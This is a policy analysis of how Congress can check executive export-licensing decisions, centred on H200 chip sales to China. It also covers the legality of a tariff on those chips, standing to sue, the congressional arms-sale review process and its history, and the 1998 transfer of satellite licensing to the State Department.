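Congress can almost certainly use the Congressional Review Act (CRA) to reverse a licensing decision issued as a rule. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, but the CRA is a separate law. In the January 2026 rule, BIS claimed an exemption only from the requirements for notice, comment and a delayed effective date. BIS has also sent Congress other export rules under the CRA, including additions to its Entity List that appear in the Congressional Record (2023).

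Republicans have also tried to use the act against BIS. In June 2024, 33 senators, including Marco Rubio, JD Vance and Tim Scott, sponsored a resolution to cancel new limits on firearms exports (U.S. Senate, 2024). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a matching resolution 24 to 23, according to The Lobby News' *H.J.Res. 164*, but it never became law.

GAO went further in May 2026, when it decided that a BIS press release counted as a rule. In the release, BIS said it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce argued that the release was only the first step toward a formal repeal and that it described how officials would use their discretion. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that BIS had told its staff to stop enforcing the whole rule, with no further step planned before that instruction took effect. If that press release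 was a rule, then a document that BIS published in the Federal Register and labeled a "final rule" very likely counts as one too.

Timing could be a bigger problem. If BIS sent the H200 rule to Congress in January 2026, the period for a fast-track vote ended long ago. If BIS never sent it, a senator could ask GAO for a decision and, by Senate custom, start that period by having the decision printed in the Congressional Record. Congress has canceled quite old agency decisions this way. A table in The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026) includes an Alaskan land plan from April 2022 that Congress canceled in December 2025 after GAO found it was a rule. BIS can be late with its paperwork. According to the Congressional Record (2026), on 4 May 2026 the House logged a rule that BIS had published in November 2025.

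#### What would disapproval achieve?

Canceling the January rule would achieve less than critics of the H200 sales might expect. It would bring back the presumption of denial, but officials can overcome a presumption, so BIS could go on approving H200 licenses one at a time. BIS would also no longer have to apply the rule's safeguards, such as independent testing and the cap on total shipments. The main gain for critics would be a ban on substantially similar rules, and that ban would outlast this administration.

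No member seems to have introduced a resolution against the H200 rule. Republicans on House Foreign Affairs had little interest in one. At the committee's January hearing, Bill Huizenga of Michigan said he appreciated the rule but would watch how BIS enforced it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

In March 2026, Elizabeth Warren and ten other Democratic senators introduced a resolution against BIS's one-year suspension of the rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Senators forced it out of committee by petition on 30 April, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 112* (2026). There is no clear sign that it got a floor vote, and BIS has since extended the suspension, judging by the title of a later rule listed in PRIA's *Commerce Eases Export Rules with Simpler License Exception Reporting*.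 Opponents would probably need a new resolution to cancel the extension.

A vote would probably have failed anyway. Democrats forced votes on other Trump administration rules that spring and lost. The count was 48 to 52 on a consumer finance rule (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026) and 46 to 48 on an immigration appeals rule (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Blocks Move to Change Trump Immigration Review Board Rule*, 2026). With at least 54 seats from January 2027, they should be able to win such votes and send a resolution to the president, who can veto it.

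The new Congress will also get another chance to review rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security submitted near the end of 2026. These should include the November rule on renting chips in overseas data centers, which also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. But a resolution cancels a whole rule, so members who want to undo the repeal would also have to give up the new limits on remote access.

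#### Licenses and private letters

The Congressional Review Act excludes rules of "particular applicability," which GAO defines as those addressed to an identified entity and based on that entity's circumstances. An export license for Nvidia to sell chips to Tencent fits that description, and federal administrative law treats licensing as deciding a case rather than making a rule. An is-informed letter probably falls outside the act for the same reason. If BIS sent the same letter to every chipmaker, a senator might argue that it had made a general rule, but nobody seems to have tested that argument.

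Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who led the 2023 review of BIS, has proposed narrowing this gap with H.R. 8284. The bill would end is-informed letters after 60 days unless BIS published them or turned them into regulations, according to Congress.wiki's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act*. Congress would then have more public rules to review. McCaul offered the proposal for the House defense bill in June 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Individual licenses would still fall outside the Congressional Review Act.

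### Refusing the money

Congress can also forbid BIS to spend money on issuing certain licenses. For example, it could add a provision, known as a rider, to the annual law that funds Commerce, barring BIS from using any of its funds to issue licenses to export H200s to China. Since BIS cannot issue a license without paid staff, the rider would work as a ban for as long as the funding law lasted, usually a year.

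Congress has used a rider on export licensing before. For years, the law that funds the Commerce Department has barred agencies from spending money to require licenses for shipments to Canada of gun parts worth up to $500 wholesale. That rider loosened controls, but one that tightened them would work the same way.

Another rider, the Wolf Amendment of 2011, barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The science office held meetings with Chinese officials anyway, relying on Justice Department advice that Congress could not interfere with the president's diplomacy. GAO concluded that the office had broken the law, but nobody was prosecuted. An administration would have a harder time making that argument about chip sales, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce.

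Riders are useful because a president who vetoes a funding bill may shut down part of the government. Trump could still veto the bill, or persuade negotiators to drop the rider. Cutting BIS's whole budget would be a poor substitute, since enforcement agents would lose money too. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows that the administration wants BIS to grow, so appropriators can offer more funding in exchange for concessions.

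Members of Congress can also question the Commerce Secretary about his budget every year. At a Senate Appropriations hearing in April 2026, Chris Coons of Delaware asked Howard Lutnick whether any H200s had gone to China, and Lutnick said none had. Coons followed up in writing (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026).

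### Holding up nominees

A senator can place a hold on a nominee by refusing to let the Senate skip its usual confirmation steps. Leaders can still force a vote, but that takes floor time, so they may prefer to make a concession to the senator.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas placed holds on dozens of Biden's nominees to press for sanctions on Nord Stream 2, a Russian gas pipeline to Germany. He lifted many of the holds in exchange for a vote on his sanctions bill in January 2022. The bill received 55 votes but needed 60, so the holds did not change the policy.

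Holds on nominees are weaker now because in 2025 Senate Republicans made it possible to confirm large groups of lower-level nominees in a single vote. Holds also can't affect Jeffrey Kessler, whom the Senate confirmed in 2025. There is no clear sign that a senator has held up a BIS nominee over the H200. From January, Democratic committee chairs can also decline to give a nominee a hearing. But acting officials can sign licenses, and by blocking nominees, critics who say BIS is understaffed would leave its senior posts empty.

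### Passing a law inside the defense bill

Unlike these other tools, an ordinary law would let Congress order BIS to deny H200 applications, cancel licenses BIS has already issued, or set performance limits for chips. To get such a law past a reluctant president, Congress usually puts it in the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than sixty years.

The closest precedent is from 2018. That April, BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The ban nearly put ZTE out of business. Trump then agreed to lift it in exchange for a $1 billion fine and changes in ZTE's management. Members of both parties objected, and in June the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defense bill that would have restored the ban. The House Appropriations Committee had already approved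 a rider to stop Commerce from easing the penalties.

Neither measure became law. The White House lobbied the negotiators who were combining the House and Senate defense bills, and the negotiators replaced the ban with limits on what federal agencies could buy from ZTE. Congress thus dropped its attempt to reverse a BIS decision. The final bill also contained ECRA, which gave BIS its permanent powers.

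The 85 votes were for the whole defense bill, so they do not show how many senators would have defied Trump over ZTE alone. But a bill this popular can survive a veto. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, mainly over legal protections for internet companies and the renaming of military bases, and Congress overrode him 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A chip provision is therefore most at risk while negotiators are deciding what goes into the bill, as the ZTE provision was in 2018 and the GAIN AI Act was in 2025. The compromise bill for 2027 is expected to contain a provision on reviewing chip licenses.

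### Is the government's share of the sales legal?

Opponents have also argued that the government is not allowed to take a share of licensed chip sales. In September 2025, fifteen Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee asked Trump to give up the 15 percent share of H20 revenue, which they called an export tax (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, *Sánchez, Ways and Means colleagues to Trump*, 2025).

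For the H200, the administration instead used the 25 percent import tariff, which Nvidia owes when the chips stop in the United States on their way to China. The tariff would be about $6,750 a chip if customs officials applied it to the sale price of around $27,000. Using the tariff looks like an attempt to avoid the legal objections to the H20 deal, though it raises others.

#### The ban on export taxes

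The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." The ban applies to Congress, so Congress could not legalize an export tax by passing a law.

The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents for exports and on insurance for export cargoes because they burden the act of exporting. It has allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as a tax on all corporate income. The government may also charge exporters for a service, but the charge must match the service fairly closely. A tariff based on the value of the chips is therefore hard to present as a fee for laboratory testing.

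Defenders can argue that the tariff is not simply a tax on exports, because Nvidia pays it when the chips enter the country, not when they leave. They can add that chips made in America and sold to China would avoid the tariff, while some chips imported for American use might be subject to it.

These arguments depend on an overlap that may hardly exist. The tariff exempts nearly every domestic use of the chips, and the chips bound for China would probably never enter the United States unless BIS required it. The administration also ruled out drawback, the refund that normally keeps tariffs from burdening goods that only pass through the country. Without that refund, the H200 tariff looks more like a tax on exports. A court could still treat the charge as an import tariff, since no earlier case is very close to this one.

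#### The ban on license fees

ECRA separately bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. Opponents say the tariff violates this ban because the administration announced the tariff and the easier licensing policy as a single deal. Defenders reply that the tariff rests on a different law and applies to imports, whether or not BIS grants a license. They might also argue that the ban covers only application fees, although "in connection with" is broad. No court seems to have interpreted the provision.

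#### The tariff law

The administration relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the president could use it to charge import fees. In February 2026 the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs and contrasted that law with Section 232, which does.

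The president can impose tariffs under Section 232, but opponents doubt that this tariff serves a purpose the law allows. Commerce found that the United States makes too few semiconductors and depends on foreign suppliers. Taxing chips that stop briefly in the United States on their way to China does little to increase domestic production or reduce that dependence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs," when the law allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports.

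The administration responds that the tariff targets a narrow group of chips important to its AI policy and gives companies a reason to manufacture in the United States. Courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway under Section 232. But ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying the H200 policy would "benefit American taxpayers." That statement makes it easier to argue that the point was to raise money.

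Ron Wyden and Richard Neal combined several of these arguments in their November 2026 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Finance Committee. They argued that Trump had disguised an export tax as a national security tariff, and that he had used a law against dangerous imports to help sell advanced chips to China. They also cited reports that Nvidia and Jensen Huang had directed at least $26 million to projects Trump favored, such as the White House ballroom. Those payments raise questions about motive, but they would not turn a lawful tariff into an export tax.

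If a court struck down the 25 percent tariff, BIS's licenses would not automatically become invalid, and Nvidia might be able to sell the same chips without paying the tariff. The ruling would stop the sales only if the administration withdrew the licenses because of the lost revenue.

### Who could sue?

A federal court will hear a case only from a person or company with standing, which requires a concrete injury the court can remedy. Nvidia has the strongest claim to standing because it pays the tariff. AMD would have one too if it imported chips under the same arrangement. But neither company has much reason to sue, since the government could respond by refusing its licenses. Importers generally have two years to challenge this kind of tariff, so a company could wait and seek a refund once it no longer needed the administration's goodwill.

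Ordinary taxpayers usually lack standing to object to how the government raises or spends money. Two Nvidia shareholders partly got around this problem by suing the company in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that ECRA forbids payments for export licenses. They asked only to see company records, so winning would not cancel the tariff or a license. No one appears to have asked a court yet to strike down the arrangement itself.

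#### Why members of Congress usually can't

Six members of Congress tried something similar in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). They had voted against a law that let the president cancel individual items in spending bills, and they argued that it weakened their votes. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because any loss of power fell on all members of Congress equally and none of the six had suffered a personal injury. A year later, New York City and a group of potato farmers challenged the same law after President Clinton canceled benefits meant for them. The Court ruled that they had standing and struck the law down as unconstitutional.

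Warren or Wyden would face the same obstacle if they sued over an H200 license. The license may contradict what they think Congress intended in ECRA, but it does not take anything from them personally. Courts are also less willing to help members who lost a vote or never held one, because Congress can still change the law.

A whole chamber has a somewhat better chance of being allowed to sue. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington let the House sue over money that Trump had moved to his border wall without its approval. The Supreme Court later vacated that ruling because the dispute had ended. The appeals court had also limited its decision to the House's constitutional power over spending, and a complaint that BIS misapplied ECRA would look more like an ordinary disagreement about a statute. The new House majority might do better by arguing that the president collected a tax that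 Congress never approved.

Members have also had some success suing for information. The same appeals court ruled in 2020 that a group of House members could sue for records that a statute entitled them to request. The Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, but the members dropped their case and the Court vacated the ruling in 2023. The appeals court's reasoning would fit a ranking member who had asked BIS for licensing files under ECRA and received nothing, but winning such a suit would produce the files without reversing the licensing decision.

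#### What ECRA leaves for a judge to decide

Even a plaintiff with standing would have trouble challenging a license, because ECRA exempts BIS's licensing work from ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but the second argument, which the Supreme Court compared to a Hail Mary pass in 2025, almost never works.

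Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not let BIS list companies for human rights abuses. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because BIS had not clearly exceeded its authority under the statute. An opponent of the H200 sales would have an even weaker case, since ECRA lets officials weigh American competitiveness and gives them very little guidance on when to refuse a license.

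The tariff is easier to challenge in court. It rests on Section 232, so ECRA's limits on lawsuits don't protect it, and a specialized trade court in New York hears such cases. But a suitable plaintiff would still have to sue. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody does, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the president can make deals like this one. Wyden and Warren signed a letter to Nvidia as "incoming Chairs" on 2 December (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Wyden's committee could write a bill saying that Section 232 does not cover goods imported only for export, though Trump could veto that too.

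### Can Commerce take a license back?

The government can reverse a licensing decision, and it has done so. Under BIS's regulations, officials can revise, suspend or revoke any export license without notice. The president can tell the Commerce Secretary to do this. A company would struggle to claim compensation for lost sales because it accepted a license that the government could withdraw.

In January 2021, during its last days in office, the first Trump administration told several Huawei suppliers, including Intel, that it was revoking their licenses. The Biden administration revoked more in May 2024, including licenses that let Intel and Qualcomm sell Huawei chips for laptops and phones. Republicans in Congress had been demanding action since Huawei released a laptop with a new Intel processor a month earlier. The 2024 revocations are one of the better examples of members helping to undo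 licenses that BIS had already granted, although the Biden administration was tightening controls on Huawei anyway.

Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks asked for something similar in March 2026, after prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. They urged Lutnick to pause and review every active license for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). They argued that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives who stood to profit. BIS does not appear to have agreed to a general pause.

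Revoking a license cannot bring back chips that have already reached China, but it could still prevent most of the H200 sales that BIS approved, since Nvidia seems to have delivered only a small part of them. Export licenses normally last four years, so many of the H200 licenses could still be valid when a new president takes office in January 2029.

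## How does Congress review arms sales, and has it ever stopped one?

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, the measure it created for that purpose. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president must tell Congress about a large sale 15 or 30 days before completing it, and a senator who objects can force a vote. Senior members usually see the sale some weeks earlier and can ask the State Department to wait. Presidents have changed or delayed a few sales because of such objections. Several members of Congress want to copy this review for AI chips, but the Trump administration has repeatedly bypassed both stages of it for arms sales since 2025.

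### Which sales Congress hears about

The US government sells some weapons itself, by signing a contract with a foreign government. American companies also sell directly to foreign buyers under State Department licenses. Section 36 of the act covers both. If a sale is large enough, the administration must notify the Speaker of the House, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations before it signs the contract or issues the license. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives these thresholds:

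| | Most countries | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 30 days | 15 days |
| Major defense equipment, such as missiles and fighter jets | $14 million | $25 million |
| Other defense goods and services | $50 million | $100 million |
| Design and construction (government sales only) | $200 million | $300 million |
| Firearms (commercial sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |

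These are calendar days, and the clock keeps running while Congress is in recess.

In 2026, the Senate printed a notice of an $80.1 million US Army sale to Greece in the Congressional Record, which anyone can read on GovInfo. Because Greece is in NATO, a sale under $100 million requires notice only if it includes at least $25 million of major defense equipment, so this one probably did. If the notice has a classified annex, any senator can read it in the Foreign Relations Committee's office. The public normally sees nothing comparable for a chip license.

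Congress set the $14 million and $50 million thresholds in 1981. Adjusted for inflation, $50 million then is about $180 million now, so committees receive notices about sales that would once have been too small to require them. A 2025 House bill, H.R. 3138, would raise the $50 million threshold to $83 million, according to congress.wiki, but it appears not to have left committee.

Congress can also monitor a sale after allowing it by not objecting. If the chair and ranking member of either committee ask, the president must give 30 days' notice before shipping goods from a government sale. If the government wants to deliver a more sensitive version than the one it described, it must report and justify the change at least 45 days before delivery.

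Some of this review process already applies to the Commerce Department. Over the past decade or so, the executive branch has moved some military goods from the State Department's control list to Commerce's, and Congress requires the same notices for any major defense equipment among them.

### Objecting before the formal notice

In February 1976, a Defense Department general wrote to Senator Hubert Humphrey, promising to give Congress early, classified notice of major arms sales. The practice has continued since, though no law requires it. Since 2012, the State Department has run it as a "tiered review," which starts 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer.

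During this period, committee leaders can ask questions, seek changes or place a "hold," which is a request not to go ahead. The State Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the department generally does not send the formal notice while a member has a hold on a sale, though it is allowed to. Tina Kaidanow, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2017 that confidentiality protected relations with the buyer while officials dealt with members' concerns.

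A hold doesn't require a vote, and a ranking member from the minority party can place one. It also comes before the president has publicly committed to the sale, so he can change the terms without seeming to back down.

The hold on selling F-16s to Turkey is probably the best-known recent example. Robert Menendez, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused for well over a year to clear the sale. The leaders of the two committees let it go ahead in January 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO. But the Biden administration also wanted Sweden in NATO, so the hold helped the president bargain with Turkey. The case is much weaker evidence that a hold can stop a sale the president is determined to make.

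### How a senator forces a vote

Once the formal notice arrives, any senator can introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. The Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to report on it. If it doesn't, a senator who favors the resolution can move to discharge it, which means taking it away from the committee. For government sales to NATO members and the other close allies in the table, a senator can do this after five days.

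Opponents of the resolution can't filibuster it. The Senate debates the discharge motion for at most an hour and the resolution for at most ten, and a simple majority decides both. One senator can therefore force the others to go on record about an arms sale, but can do much less about a chip license.

In the House, a resolution to block an arms sale gets priority only if the Foreign Affairs Committee reports it, so a chairman who supports the sale can keep the House from voting on it.

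The timetable is also tight. Suppose the president notifies Congress of a missile sale on 1 March and a senator introduces a resolution the next day. The earliest discharge vote comes around 12 March. The House still has to act, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. Even if both chambers move quickly, an override vote would probably come after the 30-day review period ends, when the administration may already have signed the contract.

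Even after missing the deadline, Congress can pass a law blocking a sale at any time until delivery. Blocking a sale that late could leave the United States owing money for breaking a contract, and it would embarrass a foreign government that thought the deal was done.

### What the Supreme Court took away

Congress originally gave itself a much stronger power to block arms sales. In 1974, worried about the growth of these sales, it required notice of government sales worth $25 million or more and gave itself 20 days to cancel one by concurrent resolution. Both chambers pass such a resolution by ordinary majorities, and it never goes to the president.

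The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The law let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension, and the House canceled his in 1975. The Court held that the House had in effect made law, because its vote changed a person's legal rights. Under the Constitution, a bill can become law only if both chambers pass it and the president has the chance to veto it.

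Unlike the clause in *Chadha*, the arms-sale clause required both chambers to agree. But it still left out the president, and two weeks after *Chadha* the Court struck down a two-chamber veto over consumer protection rules without writing an opinion. Few people doubted that the arms-sale veto was also unconstitutional.

Justice Byron White dissented, counting nearly 200 clauses in federal law that the ruling would invalidate. He argued that Congress now had to either keep power over complicated matters it had no time to manage or hand that power to the executive branch with no practical way to check its use.

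In February 1986 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Before *Chadha*, a president needed a majority in one chamber to save a sale, but now needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto.

*Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti 2026) describes this as the erosion of a "core bargain" between Congress and the president over arms sales, and argues for a joint resolution of approval, under which a sale could go ahead only if Congress passed a law allowing it. This would be constitutional, because the bill would go to the president like any other, and it would let either chamber stop a sale by doing nothing. The main problem is that Congress is often late even with bills that nearly everyone supports, so an ally waiting for air defense missiles might lose months to an unrelated fight over the Senate calendar. Requiring approval only for the largest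 or most sensitive sales would reduce this problem.

Informal holds survived *Chadha* because they have no legal force. A senator who places one asks the State Department to wait, and the department agrees voluntarily, so no court will enforce the hold if the department changes its mind.

### Five vetoes

The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2022) counts 274 attempts to disapprove sales between 1974 and March 2022, 172 by concurrent resolution and 102 by joint resolution. It lists only six joint resolutions that reached the president, who signed one and vetoed five. Congress failed to override any of the vetoes.

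| Sale | Votes to block it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Radar planes for Saudi Arabia, 1981 | House 301–111, Senate 48–52 | The resolution failed |
| Arms for Jordan, 1985 | Senate 97–1, House by voice vote | President Reagan signed it and postponed the sale |
| Missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1986 | Senate 73–22, House 356–62 | Veto; override failed in the Senate, 66–34 |
| FS-X fighter development with Japan, 1989 | Senate by voice vote, House 241–168 | Veto; override failed in the Senate, 66–34 |
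| Arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, 2019 (three resolutions) | Senate 53–45, 53–45 and 51–45; House 238–190 twice and 237–190 | Three vetoes; overrides failed in the Senate, 45–40, 45–39 and 46–41 |

#### Saudi Arabia, 1981 and 1986

In 1981 President Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia AWACS radar planes, which track other aircraft, along with missiles, refueling planes and equipment for its F-15s. Congress still had its legislative veto, so a simple majority in each chamber could have canceled the sale. The House voted against the sale by almost three to one. Reagan then gave Congress written commitments about the planes, and the resolution to cancel the sale failed in the Senate, though it would have passed if three senators had switched sides.

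Five years later Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoons, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for Stingers, small anti-aircraft missiles that one person can carry. By early May 1986 both chambers had voted to block the sale by more than three to one. Under the old rule, those votes would have stopped it. But three months earlier Congress had switched to joint resolutions, which a president can veto, and Reagan vetoed this one.

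On the day of the veto, Reagan wrote to Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, that he was taking the Stingers out of the package. The override then failed by one vote. Reagan also lobbied senators in other ways, but with a margin that small, giving up the Stingers probably saved the rest of the sale.

The two Saudi sales show fairly clearly what *Chadha* changed. Reagan needed the support of half the Senate for the 1981 sale, but in 1986, after *Chadha*, he sold most of the missiles even though about three-quarters of the senators voting opposed the sale.

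#### The Jordan exception

Congress did enact one joint resolution against a sale. It passed in late 1985, after *Chadha* but before the change in the law, and required Reagan to delay a large sale to Jordan until at least early 1986. The Senate voted 97 to 1, so Congress would almost certainly have overridden a veto, which may be why Reagan signed the resolution. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a delay and still concludes that no joint resolution has ever blocked a sale.

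#### The 2019 emergency

On 24 May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency so that 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan could go ahead. Senator Bob Menendez, then the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had been holding up the sale of some of the precision-guided bombs for about a year because of Saudi air strikes in Yemen. The declaration let the administration bypass both the waiting period and his hold.

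The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers in June, with a handful of Republicans joining the Democrats. The House passed three of them. President Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate fell 11 or 12 votes short of overriding each veto. He does not seem to have offered a concession like Reagan's on the Stingers, and he did not need to because so few Republicans opposed him.

### Who decides what counts as an emergency?

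The president can skip the waiting period by stating in the formal notice that an emergency requires the sale immediately in the interest of national security. He must include a detailed justification, but Congress did not define "emergency" or assign anyone to check the claim. The State Department's inspector general reviewed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's 2019 emergency declaration and found that Pompeo had met the law's requirements, but did not judge whether there had been an emergency.

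Presidents of both parties have used this waiver. Before 2019 they used it for sales to Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, used it three times for Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and twice for Israel in December 2023. His successor, Marco Rubio, has used it more often. In February 2025 he waived review of bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers for Israel worth just over $3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Admin Bypasses Congress To Fast Track $3 Billion In Arms Sales*.

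In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Rubio issued seven more waivers, one for Israel and six for the UAE, Kuwait and Jordan. The Standing's *State Department declares wartime emergency to bypass Congress* (2026) puts the Gulf and Jordanian sales at more than $23 billion and reports that Congress was still reviewing some of them and had never received others. It counts 11 packages, but the Congressional Research Service lists only six notices for those countries, so the total is uncertain.

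A war that threatens the buyers is a better reason for a waiver than most. But Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane* points out that manufacturers often had not yet built the weapons. If a radar will take years to deliver, waiting 30 days to sign the contract makes little difference to the buyer's defense. The administration could correctly answer that signing early gets the buyer an earlier place in the production line, but that would justify a waiver for almost any sale.

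The waiver removes the waiting period, but Congress can still pass a law to block the sale, as it tried to do in 2019. In practice, members start that effort after the administration has already committed to the sale.

### Israel, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the State Department formally notified Congress of more than $7 billion in arms sales to Israel, although Gregory Meeks, the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had not cleared them. Three weeks later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived congressional review for sales of bombs and bulldozers to Israel.

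Senate opponents of arms sales to Israel forced several votes and lost them all, but by shrinking margins. In April 2025, a motion to discharge one resolution failed 15 to 83, according to PolicySoup's *S.J. Res. 26*. A similar motion got 27 votes in July 2025, and another failed 36 to 63 in April 2026 (PolicySoup's *S.J. Res. 138*). Support more than doubled in a year, a sign to Israel and the administration that Democratic opposition is growing, but it was still 31 votes short of the 67 needed to override a veto in a full Senate.

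Holds have been slightly more effective. Everett and Mueller (2026) reported in *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel* on 18 September that Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on Senate Foreign Relations, had been holding a $2.8 billion sale since July. Meeks announced his own hold on 16 September, citing "grave, unresolved concerns" about how Israel would use the weapons in crowded parts of Gaza and Lebanon. The package includes 40,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each.

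In *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs*, Lee (2026) thought Meeks was unlikely to stop the sale because Rubio could send the formal notice anyway and declare an emergency. By early December there was no clear public sign that he had done so. Shaheen's hold had apparently lasted at least two months when it became public, so it may have caused some delay, but the State Department has not explained the timing.

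Senators also tried to request a report on Israel's human rights practices, but lost the vote 47 to 51 on 29 September, according to the U.S. Senate roll call. Either chamber can request such a report alone, without the president's signature, and the law halts security assistance to the country if the administration doesn't deliver the report within 30 days. The new Democratic majority might have the votes to request one in January. But an administration could avoid the cutoff by sending the report, and might argue that *Chadha* prevents one chamber from triggering a cutoff.

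### How much does quiet pressure achieve?

The Congressional Research Service concludes that strong opposition in Congress has affected the timing and contents of some sales and "may have dissuaded" presidents from proposing others. The evidence for these effects varies considerably.

The evidence that Congress influences arms sales is strongest for changes to a sale's contents. Reagan put his 1981 AWACS commitments and his 1986 decision on the Stingers in writing when he was short of votes. Congress later required him to certify, before the planes were delivered, that the AWACS commitments had been met. But a president who expects opposition can ask for more than he needs and then give some of it up, so a concession may be smaller than it seems.

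Pakistan's F-16s are the best example of a sale that collapsed. In March 2016 the Senate voted 71 to 24 to set aside an attempt to block the sale of eight fighters. But members objected to letting Pakistan pay for them with American military aid, and the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan didn't accept the offer before it expired in May. Although opponents of the sale had lost the Senate vote, the sale fell through because Pakistan needed the subsidy. Chinese companies buying H200s need no American money, so Congress wouldn't have that leverage over them.

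Evidence about sales that presidents never proposed is much weaker. The early review is confidential, and an official who drops a sale after a committee chair calls leaves little record. Members of Congress have reason to exaggerate their influence, while administrations have reason to deny it. There could be many such cases, but nobody outside the process can count them.

The well-documented concessions also come mostly from the 1980s, when large majorities, including many Republicans, opposed Reagan. Since 2019, presidents have mostly faced opposition from the other party and a few members of their own. The State Department has much less reason to bargain when it expects to win any vote and can declare an emergency to avoid waiting for one.

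## What happened when Congress moved satellite licensing to the State Department?

In October 1998 Congress moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which licenses weapons. Two American manufacturers had helped Chinese engineers work out why their rockets kept failing, and members feared the same lessons would improve China's missiles. The law also removed the president's power to return satellites to Commerce. Congress restored that power in the defense act for 2013, after years of complaints from satellite makers about lost business, but it kept the restrictions on China.

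### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The Reagan administration decided in September 1988 to let China launch American-built satellites. China's Long March rockets were cheap, but they were closely related to its nuclear missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair updated to 2003, one Chinese intercontinental missile also served as the booster for three series of Long March rockets. The CIA compared 11 categories of rocket and missile technology and judged six to be the same, four to be similar, and one, the warhead, to be unique to missiles.

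After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress suspended exports of satellites for launch by China unless the president waived the suspension in the national interest. Exporters then needed a waiver as well as a license. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects, the last in February 1998.

The State Department had licensed satellites since 1976. In 1992 the Bush administration began moving the less sensitive ones to Commerce, and in 1996 the Clinton administration moved most of the rest. GAO testified in 1998 that Commerce gave great weight to commercial results and State to foreign policy, but that neither could eliminate the risk it was managing.

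The split between the departments left a gap in launch monitoring that seems to have been unintended. The Pentagon sent monitors only to launches that State had licensed, so none watched three launches of satellites built by Hughes Electronics in 1995 and 1996.

### How Hughes and Loral helped

In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, Spratt counts three Chinese rocket failures in 38 months, each followed by an accident investigation that the State Department had not licensed. The last two caused most of the trouble.

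In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded with a Hughes satellite, Apstar-2, on board, and Hughes investigated for about six months. The Defense Department later concluded that Hughes had worked closely with Chinese engineers and shown them serious flaws in how they modeled the forces on the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite. Hughes had also helped them improve their calculations of how a rocket and its cargo shake together in flight. A single licensing officer at Commerce had cleared the company's report for release to China without consulting State or Defense. Hughes denied having advanced China's missiles and cited that approval.

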